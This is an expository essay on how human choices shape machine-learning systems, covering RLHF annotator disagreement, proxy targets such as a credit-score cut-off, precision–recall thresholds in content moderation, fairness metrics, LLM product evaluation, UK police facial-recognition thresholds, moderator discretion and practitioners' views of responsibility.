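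A dataset maker can also hide uncertainty by merging categories. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a much-used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The field guide behind it also included mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the dataset's maker grouped with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, because eating a poisonous mushroom is worse than passing up an edible one. But the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so later researchers can't make a different choice. Högberg and colleagues similarly object to majority votes because they hide variation that could be informative.

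A dataset that keeps every answer may include some that don't express a view at all. People often respond to survey questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators do the same. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, so whoever sets such a filter can change many of the labels. Inconsistency is a better reason to exclude someone than disagreement with the group, since a person can hold an unusual view consistently. But filtering for it could still exclude people who are inconsistent because they find the question hard.

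The right way to treat disagreement depends on why a developer hired annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators are there to extend the developer's own judgment, one who differs from the developer is mistaken. If they are there to provide evidence about which answer is better, that annotator may have noticed something the developer missed. If they have the authority to decide, the annotator has cast a valid vote.

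The paper places Anthropic's 2022 study in the second group. Anthropic's researchers didn't screen annotators for agreement and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. A Google DeepMind study from the same year also treated annotators as a source of evidence, but asked them narrower questions, such as whether an answer broke a rule against threatening statements.

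### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Annotators who agree may still have different reasons, but an RLHF comparison usually records only which answer each person picked. Arzberger and colleagues argue that values vary with the situation in three ways. People differ in what they take a value to mean, what they think honoring it requires, and how they rank it against other values. For example, two people may both find a post hateful but disagree about whether free speech matters more.

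The paper's main example is a hypothetical annotator who asks a model for advice about stress. One answer offers practical ways to cope and the other offers sympathy. The annotator is under acute stress at the time and picks the sympathetic answer. The dataset records the choice but not the annotator's stress, so training pushes the model toward sympathy for everyone, including people who need practical advice.

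One annotator's choice barely matters to a scoring model trained on many thousands of them. The model also takes the request as input, so it can learn to favor sympathy for someone who writes "I can't cope anymore" and practical advice for someone who asks how to organize exam week. The problem Arzberger and colleagues describe remains when two people type the same words but need different things. More comparisons of the same kind won't solve it, because nobody asks the annotators what they needed.

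They propose changes at three stages:

- **Annotation.** Developers would record annotators' reasons and circumstances along with their choices, and would go on asking real users after the product is released.
- **Training.** Engineers would fit several scoring models, or one that keeps different values apart, in a form that people can inspect.
- **Use.** The model would adapt to the person and situation, or look for answers that people with different values can all accept.

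Arzberger and colleagues see risks in the last two options. A model that adapts to each user can reinforce what that user already believes, while a search for common ground can fail or override minorities. Their paper is an argument about how RLHF works, not a field study, and they haven't tested the proposals. The proposals would make annotation slower and more expensive. They could also require annotators to tell a vendor about their mood, religion or health, which many would have good reason to refuse.

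*Label from Somewhere* (2026) examines something close to the first proposal, giving annotators a way to reflect on how their background affected their judgments. The annotators drew on personal experience, tried to imagine how other people would see the case, and often said they were unsure. A developer could use that information, for instance by giving hesitant choices less weight than confident ones. The study looked at how annotators reason, so it remains unclear whether a model trained on such labels would behave better.

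### The case for reuse

Practitioners can have good reasons to adopt someone else's dataset. Several participants in the interview study had few alternatives when they began. One picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, so the results could be compared fairly. Making a new dataset also takes time. The group that Jaton followed could afford the roughly $950 it spent on crowdworkers, but it also spent months choosing photos, writing software and cleaning up the results.

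When there are too many answers for people to read, practitioners also turn to ready-made software to judge them. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. The classifier or language model that judges the answers comes with its own definition of harm.

Jaton's fieldwork shows how strongly reviewers can press researchers for comparable results. In June 2014, a major conference rejected the group's paper. All three reviewers objected that the researchers had tested their software only on their own photos. One researcher complained to Jaton that the older datasets contained hardly any faces: "You always have a bird or something like this." The software would have done badly on those datasets because the group had built it for a different task. A year later, the researchers resubmitted the work to a smaller conference with the dataset as the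 main contribution, and won a prize.

The reviewers had a point, since anyone can design a test that favors their own work. But if people in a field accept only the old tests, they will never find out what those tests miss, so the researchers had a point too. Högberg and colleagues recommend that researchers build more than one ground truth for the same problem and report how the results differ, though they concede that this takes more resources.

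One participant in the interview study deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming dataset, because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them. If he was right, keeping the prompts would have meant counting harmless answers as failures. But his results can no longer be compared with results from the full set, and anyone who uses his shortened version also adopts his view of copyright. He could avoid both problems by publishing scores with and without the 100 prompts.

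A team that wants to compare its results with an earlier paper's needs the same automated judge as well as the same prompts. Wan and colleagues gave the same answers from two older Meta models to eight such judges. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 3.5% of Llama 2's answers as harmful and 7.7% of Llama 3's. A classifier made for HarmBench flagged 4.4% and 1.9%. This reverses the order, but the classifier's gap could be due to chance. The first author's labels showed almost no difference between the models. Some of the disagreement was error, because the Moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

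Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, defends shared datasets on more general grounds. He argues that the biases built into a ground truth aren't bad in themselves, because they define what the software should learn and make it possible to measure how well it does. This seems right, because a test has to count the song lyrics as a failure or not, and making either choice is better than making neither.

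A dataset can cause problems when people keep using it after the reasons for its design no longer apply. In the 1990s, researchers shrank a standard set of handwritten digits to 28 by 28 pixels because computers were slow. Högberg and colleagues note that engineers have since trained thousands of classifiers that can read digits only at that size. Miceli and colleagues suggest that a dataset's documentation should record whose categories it uses and who settled disagreements, so that later users can judge whether those choices suit their own work.

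HH-RLHF has been used beyond its original purpose. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the Anthropic researchers who made the dataset wanted to evaluate their training techniques, "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", which is one reason they let crowdworkers decide what both words meant. Obi and colleagues found that by 2024 people had downloaded the dataset at least 109,200 times and used it to train or fine-tune more than 156 models.

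## How a goal becomes a target, a metric and a cut-off

A model's target is the quantity it learns to predict. People who build a dataset from scratch can pay annotators to label the thing they care about, but many company teams have to look for a proxy in the records the business already keeps. Once a team has a target, it needs a metric and often a threshold. A metric is a formula that sums up how well the model does.

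In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas followed these choices at a large US e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes.

### From a good lead to a credit score of 500

CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or little credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Brian, a project manager, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

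The staff first had to agree on what lead quality meant. Some looked at a lead's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. The business team all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on "financeability", or how likely the person was to get a loan through the dealer. This was reasonable, since a dealer gains little from a customer who can't pay for the car.

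But dealers approved loans differently, so a person turned down by one dealer might get a loan from another. The team therefore planned to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead, and to send the lead there. The target would be the dealers' decisions, which were close to what CarCorp's customers cared about.

But CarCorp had few records of those decisions. It processed nearly two million leads in 2017, and few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they had little reason to. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting this information, and both teams looked for a substitute in the meantime. Credit scores were an obvious choice because dealers relied on them. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it had only approximate ranges, and only for about a tenth of its leads.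 The new plan was to train a model to predict the range for everyone else.

The cut-off of 500 was introduced partly to make the data easier to clean. A data scientist named Alex was trying to reconcile score ranges from different suppliers, one of which might report 476–525 and another 451–500. The business analysts then pointed out that, according to market research and word of mouth in the trade, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. Alex now needed only two groups, leads above 500, which counted as financeable, and leads below 500, which did not.

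But many leads scored between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the cut-off. Alex's models did little better than chance. Free tax data for each zip code didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would help without having it, and the company decided not to buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

Ron, a business analyst, later blamed the failure on the many different reasons people have for bad credit, most of which don't show up in the data. This explains why it is hard to sort people by whether their score is above or below 500. But Ron was by then describing that proxy as if it had been the goal, when the project had started as an attempt to find leads that dealers would value.

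Each change was a sensible response to a practical obstacle, but together they affected who might get a loan. Under the matching plan, someone with a score of 480 could still reach the dealer most likely to say yes, but with the cut-off they might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would also have carried over any bias in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cut-off might have brought dealers customers they used to overlook. The choice depends on whether it matters more to give every borrower a chance or to correct dealers' habits. The staff never openly debated this question, and they changed plans because of the data they had.

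CarCorp stopped the project, so nobody observed these effects on borrowers. The account of the early steps relies heavily on interviews from November 2017, when Brian and Ron knew how things had turned out and may have remembered a tidier process than the real one. Field notes from June support the account of the later steps, including Alex's trouble with the 476–525 range.

### Why teams swap targets

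Judging by the interviews in *Measurement as Bricolage*, CarCorp's changes of plan were fairly typical. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists working in education and healthcare, who described past projects and worked through a hypothetical one. They wanted a target that was valid, meaning that it captured the concept they cared about, but also simple, predictable, usable in other settings and affordable. When a target failed one of these criteria, they often swapped it for another or combined several outcomes into one, and sometimes they gave up.

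At CarCorp, dealers' decisions were a valid target, but the company couldn't get enough data on them. Credit scores were easier to get, but the model couldn't predict them.

A target that a model predicts well can be more dangerous than one it predicts badly, because the project goes ahead. Guerdan and colleagues mention programs that give extra care to the patients who need it most, where a data scientist might predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, since hospitals record costs and costs are often related to illness. But a patient who can't get to a clinic costs little, however ill she is, so a model could predict costs very accurately and still leave her out of the program.

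Testing the model on more hospital records wouldn't reveal the problem, because her costs are low there too. Passi and Barocas make the same point about using arrests as a proxy for crime. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, both the training data and the test data will contain that bias, so the model's score won't show it.

Guerdan and colleagues still see a good deal of skill in this improvisation. They argue that advice to define a concept first and then collect the right data is of little use to people who can't collect any. CarCorp fits this description. The data a company already records therefore has a large influence on which version of a goal it pursues.

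### What a cut-off trades

Once a model produces scores, somebody has to choose a threshold. In this invented example, a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules, and is considering two cut-offs for the same classifier:

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful posts missed | 100 | 400 |
| Innocent posts wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
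| Recall (share of harmful posts caught) | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of flagged posts that are harmful) | 15% | 55% |

If the platform removes every post it flags, moving from the low cut-off to the high one avoids 4,455 wrongful removals but misses 300 more harmful posts. That is 14.85 wrongful removals avoided for each additional harmful post missed, so the high cut-off is right only if missing one harmful post is less bad than about 15 wrongful removals. Most people would probably accept the high cut-off for spam, but many would choose the low one for credible threats because they would consider one missed threat worse than 15 wrongful removals.

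When people use the usual summary metrics, they decide how to weigh missed threats against wrongful removals, often without discussing it. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, counts the two errors equally. It is about 95% with the low cut-off and 99.1% with the high one. But a platform that removed nothing would be 99% accurate, because 99,000 of the 100,000 posts are innocent.

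The F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that stays low if either of them is low. It is 0.26 for the low cut-off and 0.57 for the high one, so a team that picked the better F1 score would choose the high cut-off whether the posts were spam or death threats. A data scientist in *Results-Actionability Gap* who worked on content moderation had chosen F1 because it was the easiest way to give colleagues a single number. She said they could follow it without necessarily knowing what an F1 score was. Separate figures for precision and recall would have been harder to explain, but her colleagues would have seen that there was a choice to make.

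*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper on the European Union's law on online platforms, links precision and recall to legal rights. It treats precision as a measure of how well a platform respects freedom of expression, since every wrongful removal interferes with that freedom. Recall measures respect for the right to non-discrimination, because a missed post may be discriminatory content that stays up. Raising the threshold therefore gives up some protection from discrimination for more freedom of expression. The link between recall and non-discrimination is clearest for posts such as illegal hate speech. For spam or fraud, recall has more to do with protecting people from nuisance or theft.

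Neither number shows whose posts the platform removes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, advises developers to adjust thresholds to avoid excessive filtering while keeping some safety benefit. It also warns that safety classifiers often overreact to content related to marginalized groups. If most of the 495 innocent posts in the example came from one small community, a calculation that weighted every wrongful removal equally would not account for the disproportionate effect on that community.

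### Who picks the number, and on what grounds

At CarCorp, business analysts supplied the cut-off from what they knew of the market. Engineers who write about their own moderation systems describe other ways of choosing thresholds. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) reports a test on 23,596 samples from Azar, a live social app. The system combined scores from ten checks, each with its own threshold, which domain experts had set by rule of thumb. The researchers' software found a combination of thresholds that caught 6.5% more violations than the experts' settings when 98.5% of flagged items had to be real violations.

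This is an improvement because the platform catches more harm with the same share of mistakes among the items it flags. But the software had to be given the 98.5% target. It could find the best thresholds for that target and for others, but it couldn't determine which target Azar should have. The researchers kept the exact recall confidential, so readers can't tell how much harm the platform missed at the 98.5% target.

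The number of available reviewers can also affect the choice of cut-off. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulation of moderation queues that helps a platform choose thresholds, because these determine how it uses its reviewers' time. In the invented example, the low cut-off would send 5,850 posts to reviewers and the high one 1,095. A platform with enough staff to review only 2,000 would have to choose the high cut-off, hire more people or leave posts waiting, whichever of the two errors its managers thought more harmful.

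Some thresholds are set when the training data is labeled. For *LionGuard* (2024), a classifier for unsafe content in a local context, three language models labeled each text. The team then had to decide whether two "unsafe" labels were enough to count a text as unsafe or whether all three were needed. They required all three because this gave more accurate labels. A text that only two models labeled unsafe therefore went into the training data as safe, and someone who later adjusted the classifier's threshold might not know about this earlier one.

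In these papers, the engineers describe their methods but say little about any disagreement. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), based on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, describes one in more detail. One team was building a system to detect fraud on money-transfer platforms, and a participant said a disagreement over how strict to make the model "came close to becoming a literal fight". The fraud specialists wanted it to be as strict as possible, while the business side wanted it to be more flexible so that it wouldn't label almost every client a fraudster.

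The team brought both sides together and told them to reach an agreement. In the end the team "gave in to the commercial point of view", and its technical manager said that the customer defines the best metric. The customers were the companies running the platforms, and people whose transfers the system might wrongly block took no part in the discussion. The companies' interest in keeping clients probably worked in these people's favor in this case, but they would have had less protection if blocking them had cost the companies nothing.

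### Choosing a measure of fairness

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and a model often can't satisfy them all. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves those 70 people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, which requires the same error rates in both. But it approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. To approve 35 people in each group, the bank would have to turn down 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who wouldn't. Someone might still prefer parity, for instance if past discrimination had caused the gap in repayment.

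Only three of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used explicit fairness measures. Another 11 relied on ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy or F1, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. Like the 80% rule for the COVID-19 dataset, a single score for everyone doesn't show whom the errors affect.

Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against one another. Six treated it as negotiable. Four treated it as a core value, and some of those four would extend a deadline for it. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another, a senior manager who knew the fairness measures well and used several of them, said his team would put fairness aside unless the product requirements explicitly included it. This suggests that better training alone wouldn't have changed what his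 team did.

Earlier research had found that practitioners' problems began before they picked a formula. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten large companies, and surveyed 267 more. Academic work concentrated on statistical definitions and algorithms to correct a finished model. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, practitioners were more concerned with collecting suitable data and with checking for bias when they knew little about users' demographics. A team that doesn't know which applicants belong to which group can't calculate either measure in the bank example.

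Even when a team has data, its usual metric may measure the wrong thing. One team in the workshops described in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* worked on text prediction and normally judged its product by how often people accepted a suggestion. One member objected that "usage is not a success metric". If speakers of one dialect accepted fewer suggestions, the team couldn't tell whether the suggestions were insulting, useless or merely unfamiliar. It devised new measures of how good the suggestions were and how bad the worst failures were. Other teams that invented metrics had trouble agreeing whether to use them.

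*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports interviews with 11 people who built recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, at seven companies with over a billion customers each. They typically wrote more than five new fairness metrics per project, and one engineer described the first ones as "intuition-based". Published metrics were hard to adapt because a recommender can be unfair to several kinds of people at once. A job site, for example, has to consider both job seekers and the advertisers who pay to reach them.

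All 11 said their companies had a fairness team, but it usually gave feedback only after the engineers had released the model for testing with real users. Most of the engineers could decide whether to follow the team's advice. Half of the participants also struggled to reuse colleagues' metrics because nobody had documented them properly. An engineer's intuition could therefore define fairness for one part of a product used by a billion people, and the next team might have no record of the engineer's reasons.

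People outside the profession may choose differently. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked stakeholders to pick fairness measures and thresholds for a credit system. Only six of the 26 who focused on outcomes used the same measure, or combination of measures, for every personal characteristic they had selected. None chose demographic parity, which AI experts often use because it is easy to implement and familiar from legal settings. The participants had no deadline and no product to maintain, so their choices may be less practical than the experts'. Still, the result is a reason for companies to ask people which measure they want rather than assume it is the easiest one.

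*Pragmatic Fairness* reports on interviews with 21 fairness specialists from universities and industry. It found that competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support led people to settle for an evaluation that was good enough.

### Evaluating products built on language models

A company that uses a loan model can eventually check whether borrowers repaid. A chatbot's answer often has no such outcome to check, and two reasonable users can disagree about whether it was good. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), an interviewee at Microsoft said coworkers had got into "so many arguments" about what counts as a bug.

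*Results-Actionability Gap* reports interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 practitioners, whose organizations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying out the system and noticing whether its answers felt right. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 13 tried some form of automated test. Some looked at public benchmarks when choosing a model, but one called these "bordering on useless" for judging a particular product.

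A vibe check can be quite systematic. One designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Another participant listed what he liked and disliked in the outputs and turned the list into written criteria. The scores and criteria still reflected each person's own taste, but made it more consistent and easier to share.

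Colleagues can also choose a metric because nobody objects to it strongly. In a meeting about evaluation at one company, designers and product managers were talking about users' experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. Relevance seemed too hard to measure, so they settled on "groundedness", or whether an answer is supported by the documents the customer provided. The product managers understood it, and it was what people "were rejecting the least". Groundedness is worth measuring because it catches answers that the model made up. But a grounded answer can still be wrong, for example when an employee asks about parental leave and the chatbot correctly quotes a policy that the company replaced last year.

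This company and the university chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues observed both used a language model as the judge. Only three of the 19 practitioners used a model judge, and another rejected the idea because he couldn't trace how the model produced its outputs. At Microsoft, where Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people and surveyed others, teams had already widely adopted model judges by 2024.

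In the survey of Microsoft staff, 65.6% reported that evaluations run by language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts to tell a real failure from random variation. 46.5% said that teams tended to choose metrics ad hoc. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people and received only 332 responses, 182 of them about language-model features, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Models have also improved since then, and current judges are probably more consistent. But even a consistent judge would give the outdated leave policy full marks if it scored only groundedness.

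The participant who kept a list of likes and dislikes found a model judge's comments more useful than its scores. He wanted it to point to specific weak passages, and he made the final decision himself.

### When a score changes nothing

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, which is the gap the study's title refers to. One reason is technical, since a product may combine a prompt, a document search system, a language model and many settings, and a low score doesn't show which of them to change. A designer of a system for municipal services said a result of 4.6 out of ten is hard to act on if you don't know what caused it.

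Feedback in words can be just as hard to use. One team gave a training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team agreed this was a problem but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, answer length or something else.

The other reason is that nobody had decided in advance what to do about a bad result. At the company that measured groundedness, a researcher asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. When she asked whether the team would withdraw the product over bad scores, "no one answers". The company had a metric and a model to calculate it, but no threshold. Another participant recalled colleagues who heard about a problem late in development and released the product anyway, promising to deal with it later.

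The researchers see vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to language models and want to support rather than replace them. This seems right for qualities such as whether a character's dialogue sounds natural. But the chatbot that the young woman tried shows the risk of relying on the team's own impressions, because it "didn't seem patronizing to us". If the value at stake is dignity, the result of an informal check depends heavily on who does it. A larger and more varied group of testers would help, and so would agreeing before testing starts on what kind of complaint is serious enough to delay a release.

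### A threshold that outsiders could contest

A dispute over police facial recognition in Britain shows that a number is easier to challenge than an impression. Police compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos, and the software returns possible matches above a confidence threshold. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used police documents to reconstruct how this threshold changed.

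In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council had the threshold raised, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced possible matches then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

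Without the figures, outsiders would have little to examine in this argument between "fairness" and "operational effectiveness". The figures show roughly what the police gave up for fairness, and for how long they were willing to do so. But the case for reversing the change has a gap, because the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't separate lost correct matches from lost false ones. In the invented example, we could compare 300 missed harms with 4,455 spared posts. A similar comparison here would need the number of real suspects the higher threshold missed, which the published figures don't include.

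The government's release of test results in December 2025 allowed other people to object. Police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, criticized the system's "in-built bias" in a statement from their association, the APCC. The campaign group Liberty (2025) criticized the police for continuing to use a system they knew was biased. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, replied that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

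The test results also showed that, at certain settings, the existing system produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use, so the public couldn't tell whether it was one of those settings.

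## Where practitioners use their own judgment

Rules and thresholds still leave many decisions to the people who apply them or build software around them. A moderator may have to interpret a rule when a post could be a threat or a joke, or decide what to do about something harmful that no rule mentions. She knows she is making a judgment about values and can ask a colleague. An engineer who chooses the format of a summary for what seem like technical reasons may not realize that this is also a judgment about values, and no one may notice that the format serves some readers better than others.

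The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers, social workers and others who apply public policy to individual people also make policy through the discretion they use. He called them "street-level bureaucrats". If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but officers never stop anyone doing 72, the limit in practice is higher than the one the legislature passed. Lipsky attributed much of this to workload. A teacher wants to respond to each child but has a whole class to manage, so she develops routines, and those routines limit the education the children get.

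### Interpreting a rule in a hard case

Content moderators fit Lipsky's description well, because they decide about one person's post at a time and always have more waiting. In *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023) report interviews from one week in late 2020 with 19 of the roughly 40 people on the trust-and-safety team of a mid-size chat platform they call FanBase. FanBase employed its moderators directly and, according to its head of policy, paid them an average of $90,000 a year, which is unusually high for this work. It expected established moderators to deal with 500 reports a week, or one every five minutes or slightly less in a 40-hour week.

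One analyst said he could recognize gore in under two seconds from his own visceral reaction, and that this was enough to warn the user, delete the post or ban the user. These penalties differ in severity, so a moderator may still have to choose between them when the violation is obvious. Reports of extremism took longer. A ban on hate speech doesn't specify how much suspicion justifies a closer look, and the head of the anti-extremism team described weighing users' privacy against the likelihood that a chat room contained seriously harmful hate speech.

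A white supremacist event influenced how the team handled doubtful cases. Far-right extremists had used FanBase to plan it a few years earlier, and people were injured and killed there. One specialist said it was better to be a little too strict than to have someone die and FanBase end up in the newspaper. The team had in effect lowered its threshold for acting against extremism, without writing down a number, to protect both people's safety and the company's reputation.

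Before deleting a very large chat room, FanBase's moderators posted in a "second opinion" channel and waited for a colleague to agree. This was a quick check on one decision and didn't change the rule. TSPA describes weekly "edge cases" meetings at small companies that also aim to clarify the policy, so that the next moderator doesn't face the same doubt.

A specialist at FanBase recalled that when the team was small, about ten people would sit in a circle and talk for 10 or 20 minutes, and then everyone understood what to do without writing it down. This stopped working as the team grew to 40 people, 16 of them analysts hired during the pandemic. New analysts couldn't look up conversations they had missed, and the company set up a formal policy team.

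The FanBase study relies on what moderators said about their decisions. For *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) also watched moderators at work in 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 volunteer moderators and 13 ordinary members. The research was a joint project of the consultancy ReD Associates and Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds moderation tools.

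In one Reddit community, a long-standing user wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. The moderator removed the post without a warning because the phrase had set off fights before, though she or he didn't think the user meant to start any violence. The post would have passed Facebook's old four-detail test for threats, since it names no time, place or target. In a community about gender and identity, someone replied to a post with a long personal story that included the words "I'm a real woman", which could be an affirmation or an insult to trans women. The moderator looked at the user's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and the user under the rule against discrimination.

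Neither decision follows from the words of the post. The moderators in the study considered what the user intended and how the comment was likely to affect the community. To judge this, they regularly looked at the rest of the thread, the user's history, the community's norms and what was happening across the platform at the time. But Abonizio and colleagues saw two moderators with the same evidence reach different conclusions, depending on their standing in the community.

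### Filling a gap

Around the 2020 US election, FanBase's moderators noticed more false "Stop the Steal" claims in right-wing chat rooms, but the company had no policy on misinformation. An analyst told Roberts and colleagues that the team debated whether to act against individuals or whole rooms, and how severely. Most of the team leaned left. The analyst thought they might be giving these rooms too much leeway for fear of seeming biased, but team members also asked whether their own politics were making them too emotional about the issue. They considered the company's image too.

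After an hour or two the team had reached no real conclusion, and the analyst thought they had ended up warning some of the users. Roberts and colleagues see this as a first attempt at a company-wide policy, and credit FanBase with involving its front-line staff. A warning would at least have been a mild response, but the users had no part in the discussion and there was no rule they could have read beforehand.

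Moderators sometimes deliberately relax their written rules. The moderators of a Discord server about UFOs told researchers that they allowed no personal attacks or spam, but the researchers then found a "conflict-resolution" channel where members insulted and spammed each other for hours. The moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there, under implicit rules. All 13 communities the researchers studied had a time or place where moderators relaxed the written rules, which an interviewer who asked only about the rules could easily have missed.

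### Choices that look technical

At CarCorp, the credit-score cut-off of 500 helped a data scientist clean his data, but it could also have determined which borrowers reached a dealer. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu looks for similar choices in the Belgrade AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese nonprofit that trains diplomats. He observed the laboratory from October to December 2023 while working for the nonprofit as a paid intern. The laboratory was building a system to transcribe and summarize international conferences.

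The staff had to define a summary for the software. A linguist taught them to break conversations into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to treat answers as arguments, so they instructed the software to extract each speaker's key points and supporting facts. But the organization's lead reporter, who had covered the same annual conference for years, only cared about what was new. Wu drew flowcharts of panel discussions, based on the few he had attended, and turned them into instructions for the model.

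Suppose a delegate answers a question about sanctions by praising the hosts. A summary of key points and facts might omit the exchange because he made no argument, even though a diplomat might find the evasion the most interesting part of the session. Someone reading the code could see what the system extracts, but not that the format came from a debater or what other formats the staff could have used.

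Wu also followed a problem with the system's chatbot, which searched the transcripts for passages similar in meaning to a user's question and based its answer on them. The laboratory's manager worried about passages like one saying that Donald Trump wants a wall on the southern border. If Trump was president at the time, the wall was probably the US position; otherwise, it was his own. A short passage may not show whether he was president, so the chatbot could misinform a diplomat about a government's policy.

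The manager called this a performance problem and never described it in ethical terms. That did no obvious harm, because he treated it as urgent and the laboratory experimented with ways to fix it. The label could matter more if a fix made the chatbot slower, because engineers would then probably weigh accuracy against speed themselves, without asking which mistakes diplomats would accept.

Programmers already log changes to their code, but these logs mostly record what changed and not the circumstances. Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", a second record kept by a social scientist or ethicist who works inside the laboratory. An entry might note that the staff chose the key-point format on a debater's advice, and that the lead reporter wanted something different. An auditor could later use the entry to ask whether the format suited the people who relied on the summaries.

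Nobody has tested the method, and Wu acknowledges that one person can't record the background to every small change. He argues that every design decision is ethical as well as technical, but that doesn't help an observer decide which ones to record. It may be more practical to record choices where a different option would have changed what some group of people got from the product. Access is another obstacle, because Wu found that laboratories show more to observers who can program well.

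### Whose job a value choice is

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) asked who practitioners think is responsible for the ethics of their systems. They interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies, and let them define "ethics" themselves.

Participants spread the responsibility widely. Many started with the law. One said that organizations first ask whether a use of data is legal, while the question of whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another relied on the employer's ethical motto but couldn't remember what its letters stood for. A third said that "ultimately, it's up to the client". Once a product was in use, participants also assigned responsibility to its users and to the machine, which might learn to do things nobody had intended.

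The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves because others were "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Clients and executives could set goals but rarely understood the technology, so practitioners settled the details alone. One participant said that when executives ask for more profit, data scientists may maximize clicks, and the company's advertisements can end up on a neo-Nazi site that nobody wanted to support. Another admitted that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences and expectations".

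Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, trace part of this attitude to how engineers build software. They interviewed 27 AI engineers, 26 of them men, in industry, universities and open-source projects. Engineers divide large programs into modules that people can use without knowing how they work inside, which makes complicated software manageable. Widder and Nafus argue that this also encourages engineers to think of harm as belonging to somebody else's module.

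One participant had built a translation demo from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had made it. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with bias in the translations, because the demo wasn't a finished service and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He believed that final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. But a client could just as easily assume that the supplier had checked.

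Engineers further from the final product felt even less responsible. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Being close to the customer didn't always make engineers feel more responsible. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the clients, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

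These engineers have a point, since nobody can foresee every use of a general tool. Widder and Nafus accept this and criticize ethics checklists that assume an engineer can see the whole system. They would rather people take responsibility within the working relationships they already have or could build. The translation engineer, for example, could tell the next team which kinds of bias he hadn't tested for.

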